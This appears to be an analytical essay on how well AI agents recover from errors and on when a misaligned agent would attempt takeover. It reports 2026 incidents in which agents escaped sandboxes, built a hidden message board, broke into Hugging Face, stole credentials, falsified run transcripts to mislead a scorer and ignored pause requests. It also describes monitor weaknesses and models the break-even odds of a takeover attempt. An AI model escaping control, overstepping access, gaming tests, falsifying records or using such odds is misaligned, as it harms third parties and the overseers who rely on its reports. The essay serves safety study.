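*The Horizon Gap*, a survey, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. It cites *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues. The survey also cites a January 2026 study by Li in which a weaker model corrected a larger share of its errors than a stronger one. GPT-3.5 solved 66 percent of the problems and corrected 27 percent of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94 percent and corrected 17 percent.

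Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem rather than making an arithmetic mistake. If so, self-correction could get worse as models improve. But the evidence is thin, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five of them, and its confidence interval overlaps with GPT-3.5's. DeepSeek also ended up much more reliable, with 25 of the 500 problems still wrong, compared with 123 for GPT-3.5.

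Agents that use tools depend on feedback from their surroundings for much of their recovery from errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs, and they never noticed the mistake in 38.5 percent. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

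Recovery varied widely with the kind of work. In software engineering, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. In command-line work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19 percent of the time, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to poorer feedback.

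Agents recover from a larger share of their errors when the feedback is very good. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents turned design files into web pages and produced teaching material, while automatic checks gave them a diagnosis of each problem and, in some cases, the next action required. The agents recovered from 70.3 percent of the errors observed. A misaligned agent would get similar help with some technical errors, such as a script that crashes, but it would get no automatic warning that an engineer had become suspicious.

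### How many errors agents repair

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) trained a model to recover better from errors, after a preliminary study that counted errors step by step for one small model, Qwen3-8B, on two tests of tool use. GPT-5.6 Terra judged which steps were wrong and which errors the agent later repaired. Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7 percent of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in 14.2 percent of the runs that contained any.

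The share of runs that a model fully corrects depends heavily on how many errors it makes. Qwen3-8B recovered from similar shares of erroneous steps on the two tests, 19 percent and 17 percent. But it fully corrected 18 percent of runs with errors on the first test and only 3 percent on the second, where it made errors at nearly twice as many steps.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found much more recovery in larger models. They collected 1,403 errors agents made in ordinary computer and web tasks. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52 percent, typically within two or three steps. Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they count errors. If an agent fails at the same thing four times before getting it right, Duan and colleagues count one recovered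 error, while a count of erroneous steps includes all four failures.

Three of the models worked on the same set of computer tasks, though not every run survived the researchers' checks. The counts give these averages:

| Model | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

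Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors as its predecessor and repaired more of them, so its unrepaired errors fell by two thirds. This is the opposite of the pattern in Li's mathematics problems, although one pair of models cannot establish a trend. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired, because it made fewer errors overall. It is therefore hard to judge an agent's reliability from its recovery rate without also knowing its error rate.

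Recovering from only some of the errors in a run did not help much. Agents completed 60 percent of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18 percent of those in which they recovered from only some, and 21 percent of those in which they recovered from none. So agents sometimes completed a run despite errors they had not recovered from.

### Returning to a checkpoint

People can make recovery easier by giving an agent a way to go back. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Before each of the model's decisions, the system saves the agent's context (the instructions, messages and tool results it is working from) and the state of the files in its workspace. If the agent later concludes that it is stuck, it looks through summaries of these checkpoints, picks one, and writes a note on what it has learned. The system then restores the context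 and files to that point and adds the note to the context, so that the agent can try something else.

In one example, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue image files, including six that were deliberately malformed. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. The agent had AgentRewind, so it returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs to the library, and finished the task with the right setting. An agent without AgentRewind made the same mistake and created new malformed files, but they did not match the originals, and it failed the task.

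On 82 engineering assignments, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where the rate rose from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 failed runs with and without AgentRewind. The agent recovered in 30 percent of the runs with it and 8 percent without it.

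These results depended on a checker that let the agent keep trying after it failed. When the agent submitted unfinished work in the engineering assignments, the checker described the first unmet requirement, and the run ended only after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. An agent attempting to cause a catastrophe would not get a second submission if people stopped it at the first visible failure.

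AgentRewind can restore files because it has a record of their earlier contents and permission to overwrite them. It has neither for an outside server, so it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, as Zhuang and colleagues state. It also cannot restore an engineer's state of mind. In the opening example, returning to a checkpoint would bring back the configuration file but leave the email in the engineer's inbox. It would also remove the email from the agent's context, so the agent might send the same request again unless it had mentioned the email in its note.

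Restoring an agent's context without restoring its files can be worse than restoring neither. When Zhuang and colleagues did this, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent without AgentRewind. An agent that returned to an earlier context after a visible failure would have a similar problem, because the people around it would still remember the failure.

### When people have noticed

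Whether an agent can recover from being noticed depends partly on its own actions, such as explaining the error convincingly or already having a copy running elsewhere. But it depends mostly on whether observers investigate, how quickly they act, and whether they can reach every machine the agent is using. The same agent could therefore recover often in one company and never in another.

Observers can also fail to find the cause of an error. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best found it in 27 percent of software runs and 32 percent of command-line runs. People who relied on such a model to investigate an incident might trace the damage to the wrong step. However, a small model the researchers trained for this task did better than the leading ones. Investigators also might not need to find the first mistake, because one plainly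 suspicious action could be enough to make them shut the agent down.

Some errors leave damage that the agent cannot hide by repairing its own work. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, three quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The run still counted as a success. The owner of the experiment would presumably notice the loss, even if the agent did not.

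The two kinds of recovery can also work against each other. An error message helps an agent notice its mistake, but the same message may go into a log that people read. Suppose half of an agent's errors produce a message. The agent repairs 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the others, so it repairs half of all its errors. People notice 40 percent of the errors that produce a message and none of the others, or 20 percent overall. They stop the attempt whenever they notice an error. If repair and discovery were unrelated, the attempt would survive 40 percent of errors. In this example it survives only 32 percent, because people tend to notice the errors that the agent could have repaired.

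### Which recovery rates can stand for r

Both kinds of recovery enter into r, the share of errors after which an attempt can continue. If people notice a share v of the errors, the agent repairs a share t of those they miss, and the attempt survives a share x of those they notice, then

r = (1 − v)t + vx

Only some of the measured rates are suitable estimates of t. Rates from Duan and colleagues come closest, because they count errors before the agent has repaired them and include how many errors there were. They probably underestimate t somewhat, since some unrepaired errors do no lasting harm. Li and Cai's 18.7 percent is also a share of errors, but it describes one small model and depends on another model's judgement. Their 14.2 percent is a share of runs, so it cannot be used for r. The 30.5 percent of runs that agents solved after a first mistake cannot be used either, because it already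 includes the effect of every later error in the run.

Hu and colleagues measured recovery only from errors that the agent had already failed to undo. This leaves out errors that an agent corrects straight away, so their figures are too low for t. The *LH-Bench* and AgentRewind results suggest what t might be when a checker points out the agent's mistakes, but they would be too high for errors that the agent has to discover by itself.

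Even a suitable recovery rate gives the wrong answer if it is applied to the wrong failure rate. A benchmark counts a run as failed only after the agent has had a chance to repair its errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 40 of 100 runs and repairs it in 30 of those 40. The benchmark's failure rate is 10 percent. Someone who knows that the agent repairs 75 percent of its errors might reduce this to 2.5 percent, but that counts the same repairs twice. For an attempt made up of ten such tasks, the double counting would raise the estimated chance of success from 35 percent to 78 percent. METR's time horizons already include the agent's own repairs, so a forecast based on T50 or T99 should add recovery only for something the benchmark did not allow, such as another try after a failed run.

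No measured rate can stand in for x, the share of noticed errors that the agent survives. The value of x matters more when people notice more of the errors. Suppose an agent errs at 1 percent of steps and repairs 66 percent of the errors people miss, which is the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If people notice one error in ten, the agent has a 67 percent chance of completing 100 steps when every noticed error stops it, and a 70 percent chance when it survives half of them. If people notice half of the errors, the same change in x raises its chance from 51 to 66 percent.

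## What happened after visible failures in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke out of their restrictions, and people found out. How those people responded is the best evidence so far on whether one visible failure ends an attempt. At OpenAI, staff or monitoring systems noticed agents breaking the rules three times before anyone stopped the model responsible, and by then its agents had broken into another company. This evidence is indirect because most of these agents seem to have been trying to pass a test, and people might react differently to an AI that was plainly trying to gain power.

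### Three warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's agents had begun misusing an internal package service two months earlier, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and let them fetch software from the service. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way through the service to the internet.

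Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents already had administrator access to the package service, and they used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

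| Date | What people or monitoring systems noticed | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No known action |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Nothing |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the package service | The service, and cybersecurity tests until 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | The active ExploitGym runs |
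| 20 July | A match with credentials stolen from Hugging Face | The whole ExploitGym test |
| 23 to 25 July | The extent of the model's role | All use of the model, then its training |

The scanning on 27 June was already a visible failure, because responders connected it to the agents. Neither the scanning nor the takeover that responders found on 5 July was terminal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how important the message board was.

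In July, responders repaired the package service but did not change the model. The agents that found the new route on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the original message board was in use. OpenAI found that cheating of this kind had become more common during the training, which had then reinforced it. The behaviour therefore returned in new runs after its exposure, although responders had wiped the old messages. No agent had to survive or plan ahead for this to happen.

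OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own network led responders to the agents. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, there might have been no alert. OpenAI's connection to the intrusion would probably have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

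Apart from a brief halt in early July, OpenAI did not stop the test runs until 19 July. That was 54 days after agents reached the internet in May, 22 days after the alert in June, and eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The agents' activity continued after three of the first four occasions in the table, which would put x, the share of noticed errors that an attempt survives, at 75 percent. But the case is not a fair sample, because if OpenAI had stopped the agents after the first warning, there would have been no intrusion and few people outside the company would have heard of them.

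### How the agents got by despite their errors

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 joined the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

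Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the answers. But they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack gained them no points.

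This was a serious error of judgement, and the agents made many smaller ones. Several of their attacks failed. They interfered with each other's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause. However, one agent's failure seldom hindered the others much. An agent that found a security flaw described it on the board, and others could continue from there. Some agents took part in experiments that might ruin their own test results to gather information for the rest. When one prominent agent needed help organising the work, it named a successor, which sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

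The attack resembled the case in which many copies try and only one has to succeed, except that these copies also learned from each other. In that case, catching one copy protects people only if they then stop the others, and OpenAI did not stop them until 19 July. Activity had already fallen sharply by then. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The attack may have wound down without anyone intervening, because the test runs finished.

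The agents also tried to conceal what they had done by looking for ways to alter the records of their runs. METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were meant to mislead the scorer. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But whatever the agent's reason for changing a transcript, a security team that relied on it could also be misled.

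METR's investigation did not cover the events of May and June or OpenAI's response. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### From one test to all frontier training

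Once OpenAI investigated in earnest, the agents could not keep their access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut off the parts of the package service that the agents used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights, the files that make up a model. It stopped all training of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found one more saved version of the model that it had missed and that was still in light use.

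The failure on 19 July was terminal for this model, but the consequences for OpenAI's other models were milder. OpenAI paused some work with its most advanced models in its research clusters immediately after the incident, according to its August post on its new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training for two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

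OpenAI paused only partly because of the intrusion. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. The company was also worried about the hacking abilities of Astra, the model it was preparing to release. AI safety experts had told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's own rules were supposed to require a pause if its models had reached the level of risk the attack suggested. It is therefore hard to tell how long OpenAI would have paused over the visible failure alone.

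The new safeguards make a repeat of June less likely. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule staff would have been expected to stop the run. The extra monitoring increases the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 percent.

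OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. It had switched some of them off to measure the models' full capabilities. The long delay in July may therefore overstate how long similar behaviour would last in a product, though a misaligned agent might prefer to act where companies relax their safeguards.

### Breaches that came to light later

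The public learned about break-ins by Anthropic's agents after a longer delay. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that misconfigured tests dating back to April had allowed three models to enter the systems of real organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 14 August, the company maintained that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

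Outside testers found similar behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade real software developers to approve malicious code, as TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) reports. Technical skill alone would not have been enough, because the plan could work only if the developers noticed nothing wrong. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day, including one in which an agent broke into a real website.

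In June, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected, according to the Macedonian news report *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* from Denar.mk.

Over the summer, OpenAI agents that were searching US federal websites went beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. In one, agents found access keys for a Department of Education data service, though they gathered only public information. In the other, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that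 evaluates AI systems, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an education department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

These delays are common. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first action to a company disclosing the incident was 70 days. Companies may have noticed some incidents long before they disclosed them, so 70 days is an upper limit on the median time to detection. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

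A silent failure can also become visible later. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Finding an error months later is too late to stop an attempt that takes a week, but it could still end one that depends on staying hidden for a year, because investigators could keep checking old logs.

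### A faster response in September

OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, dates the incident to 20 September. The pause must have begun the same day, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Condon's article connects the pause with the incidents on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before announcing the pause. In October, OpenAI attributed the pause to the research model.

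After agents first reached the internet in May, OpenAI took about 40 days to briefly halt its cybersecurity tests and nearly two months to shut down ExploitGym. In September, a smaller breach led to a much broader pause within about a day. This is what we would expect if observers learn from earlier failures, and it suggests that estimates of x based on the summer's events would be too high for a later attempt at the same company.

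During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked internet access before resuming training. It reported finding no easy route to the internet that would also have let agents hide from its monitors. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

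Incidents continued after training resumed. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. The disclosure came only a few weeks after the event, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI was unsure of the cause.

### METR's assessment in May

Before most of these incidents became public, METR had studied how well agents could carry out and hide such actions. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges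 and records of past misbehaviour. One of its researchers, David Rein, also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned AI.

The report concerns rogue deployments, which are groups of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

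Rein could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But METR points out that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read much of a model's reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he found that the monitoring did not have a high chance of catching any particular rogue action by a misaligned model. But the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant, and he expected people to catch it within days, or weeks at most. They could then find and reverse most of what it had done.

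METR's reasons for expecting failure are close to the argument that an agent would have to be highly reliable to cause a catastrophe. To spread between computers and avoid shutdown for weeks, an agent would have to complete a long chain of steps without a single catastrophic mistake. It would have to keep its access, set up backup copies, and leave consistent records in case anyone investigated.

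The agents METR tested were poor at evading monitoring. They disguised commands in ways that made them more conspicuous, and gave incoherent justifications. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. METR found the same weakness in other work where agents could not use trial and error. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in any of four runs when given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make money.

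The events at OpenAI fit part of this assessment. The agents made obvious mistakes, such as crashing the service they depended on, and they lost most of their access within a day once responders were looking for them. Rein's estimate of days or weeks also holds if it refers to the first sighting, since an OpenAI team saw the message board in May. But the agents did not need to get every step right, because nobody acted on their early mistakes. METR's conclusion depended on an active investigation, and for almost two months no investigation was looking for the right thing.

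Rein's estimate applied to Anthropic, and he imagined a model with hostile goals that would try to stay hidden. The OpenAI agents hid very little from their developers and often wrote openly about what they were doing. Their failures therefore show how quickly a company reacts to agents that are easy to see. An agent that hid carefully might escape notice for longer, but it would also have to avoid the kinds of mistakes METR observed.

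### Would people stop a bid for power sooner?

The events at OpenAI show that one visible failure does not always end an attempt. It is less clear whether they provide much evidence about takeover attempts. METR's May assessment found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack went further than earlier incidents, but its purpose was to pass a test.

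People have reasons to treat cheating leniently, since companies know that models cheat and can fix the test or change the training. If investigators found a model planning to escape for good, they would have less reason to believe that a repair had solved the problem. OpenAI did widen its response as the damage became clearer, from a single service to a single model and finally to all training of its most capable models. It called the July incident a "warning shot". A bill introduced in Congress that month, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

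But a harsher response would begin only when people recognised what the agent was trying to do. In July, the agents acquired internet access, stolen credentials, administrator rights and a way to communicate, and they experimented with falsifying records. An agent trying to escape would need most of the same things. Someone who saw only the network scan of 27 June could not have told whether the agents were trying to get a better score or a permanent foothold. The more often agents cheat in this way, the easier it becomes to mistake an attempt to gain power for more cheating.

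OpenAI's newer rule avoids some of this difficulty, because staff are supposed to pause the activity whatever the agent's motive. The agent's reasoning may also reveal its purpose. METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, which made monitoring likely to work. But David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a former team leader at Anthropic, expects that models could become much better at hiding their activity within six to 12 months, Denar.mk reports. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that companies had quickly tightened containment after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with the models.

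Commercial and political pressure could also shorten a response. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days. A short pause may be enough if it leads to better safeguards. OpenAI also locked away the model that led the July attack, but if several models shared the same unintended goal, stopping one would not end the danger from the others.

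The value of x could plausibly be high for an early error that looks like ordinary cheating, at a company that does not automatically pause after an alert. It should be much lower once people understand that an agent is trying to escape their control. No incident in 2026 shows how much lower, because none of the agents that people caught was clearly trying to escape.

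## At what odds a misaligned agent would try

No agent clearly tried to escape in 2026, perhaps because none had that goal or because those that had it thought their chances too poor. An agent's decision depends on what it expects to gain or lose, so it may not try even if it could succeed, or may try even if it will probably fail. The odds at which it would act can therefore be far lower than the reliability it needs to succeed.

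### Break-even odds

Let V_c be the value to the agent of complying with the people who run it, V_f the value of trying and failing, and V_s the value of trying and succeeding. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is pV_s + (1 − p)V_f. This equals the value of complying when

p = (V_c − V_f) / (V_s − V_f)

A misaligned agent's break-even odds are the chance of success at which trying to cause a catastrophe is worth as much to it as complying. If complying is worth 10 to the agent, failing 0 and succeeding 100, the break-even chance is 10 percent, and above that the agent gains on average by trying.

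In the 100-step example, where any error ends the attempt, an agent has a 10 percent chance of success if it gets each step right 97.7 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance, it would need to get each step right 99.89 percent of the time. An agent willing to try at 10 percent odds would therefore start while its error rate per step was still about 22 times too high for a 90 percent chance.

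Whether an agent has good reason to start depends on its chance of success over the whole attempt, including retries. The agent with a 1 percent chance per try can retry after silent failures, which gives it a 91 percent chance overall. It would have good reason to start even if its break-even odds were 80 percent.

The break-even odds change a great deal with the values:

| Complying | Failing | Success | Break-even odds |
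|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | −50 | 100 | 40% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The last row is an extreme case. The agent gets nothing it wants under human control, so it has nothing to lose and would try even at odds of a million to one against success. But an agent that cannot overpower everyone else might still get part of what it wants by trading with people, arguing for its goals or seeking legal rights. These options make complying more valuable and raise the break-even odds of success.

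The agent in the fourth row expects people to react mildly if it fails. If they patch the security gap and keep running the same model, the agent loses little by failing, so it may as well try at odds of one in fifty. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents kept running after several visible failures. A misaligned agent that learned of this could reasonably conclude that it would lose little by failing, at least if its attempt looked like ordinary cheating.

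An agent acts on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. It may suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test. Suppose it would succeed 40 percent of the time if the opportunity were real, but it believes that three in four such opportunities are staged. It would then estimate its chance of success at 10 percent. Staged opportunities can therefore deter an agent if it cannot tell them from real ones.

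### Agents that prefer a sure thing

The numbers 10, 0 and 100 have so far measured how much the agent values each outcome. If they are amounts of resources instead, the break-even odds depend on how much the agent values additional resources. The odds stay at 10 percent for a risk-neutral agent, which values every unit equally. A risk-averse agent values each additional unit less, so it needs better odds. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the three outcomes are worth 3.16, 0 and 10, and the break-even odds are 32 percent.

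Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train AIs to be risk-averse and then pay them to cooperate. A risk-averse AI would settle for far less than a risk-neutral one, which would want more than half the universe if it had a 50 percent chance of taking over all of it. The risk-neutral AI might not believe such an offer, and if it received that much, it could use those resources to seize the rest.

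The proposal recommends a particular utility function, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, and α determines how risk-averse it is. With α at 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $394 has a utility of 0.98. Utility can't exceed 1, so the agent values the whole universe hardly more than a few hundred dollars. The agent's willingness to take a given gamble also stays the same as it gets richer.

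Forethought considers an AI that has a 50 percent chance of rebelling successfully and thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promised. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that offer is worth the same as about 10 cents a day.

These numbers fit the break-even formula. If failing leaves the agent with nothing, and it expects a payment of x dollars with probability q, its break-even odds are q(1 − e^(−αx)). For large payments this is almost q, so the agent rebels only if it thinks success is more likely than payment. If it were certain of receiving $800, it would need a 99.97 percent chance of success to rebel.

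The payment depends heavily on α. For an AI with an α 10,000 times smaller, the required offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable AI. But an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come. People would also have to pay every running copy of the AI if each copy cares only about its own income.

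Forethought accepts that payments would not stop an AI that was more confident of taking over than of getting paid. It expects less powerful AIs to come first, and these would have to take into account tests, monitoring and failed training runs. The plan also works only if an AI trained on small gambles stays risk-averse when it has a chance to take over. A misaligned agent might only pretend to be risk-averse during training. Forethought is cautiously optimistic, mainly because many degrees of risk aversion would work and trainers can easily check which gamble an AI chose.

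Critics object that risk aversion may only delay attempts until they are more likely to succeed. A risk-neutral agent that tries at 10 percent odds will fail 90 percent of the time, and a failure might alert people. A cautious agent that holds off until its odds reach 90 percent gives no such warning while it waits. If one failed attempt were always enough to make people solve the problem for good, the risk-neutral agent would be much safer, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The cautious agent would be equally safe only if people had an 89 percent chance of solving the problem while it waited.

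That comparison assumes that people learn everything they need from one failure. If a failed attempt led to a solution only half the time, and a later attempt succeeded 90 percent of the time if there was no solution, risk-neutral agents would pose a total risk of about 50 percent. The cautious agents would then be safer if people had at least a 44 percent chance of solving the problem during the delay.

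People could also use the delay productively. Forethought suggests paying AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to do safety research. But an AI that accepts a deal in a laboratory would alarm the public less than one that has tried to take over. Companies might also retrain their models until none accepted a deal, which might produce a model that hides its goals better.

### A model in which takeover never fails

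Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an agent would gain by seizing control. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. It values a reward one step later at γ times its present value, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. While people are in control, they shut the agent down with probability p at each step. The agent can end this risk by taking over, which costs it C once. Complying and taking over are then worth

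V_comply = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

V_takeover = γ / (1 − γ) − C

If takeover requires giving up no reward, the agent prefers it when its discount factor γ is above 1/(1 + √p), where p is the chance of shutdown per step. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown, the threshold is about 0.91, and an agent with a γ of 0.99 would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to take over. With a γ of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, it would give up at most 3.74 steps' worth.

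Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, so these thresholds measure an agent's motive and leave out its ability. The model is easy to extend. If a takeover succeeds with probability s and failure leaves the agent with nothing, the expected reward from trying is sγ/(1 − γ) − C. With no cost, the break-even odds are:

| Patience (γ) | Chance of shutdown per step (p) | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|
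| 0.9 | 10% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 1% |

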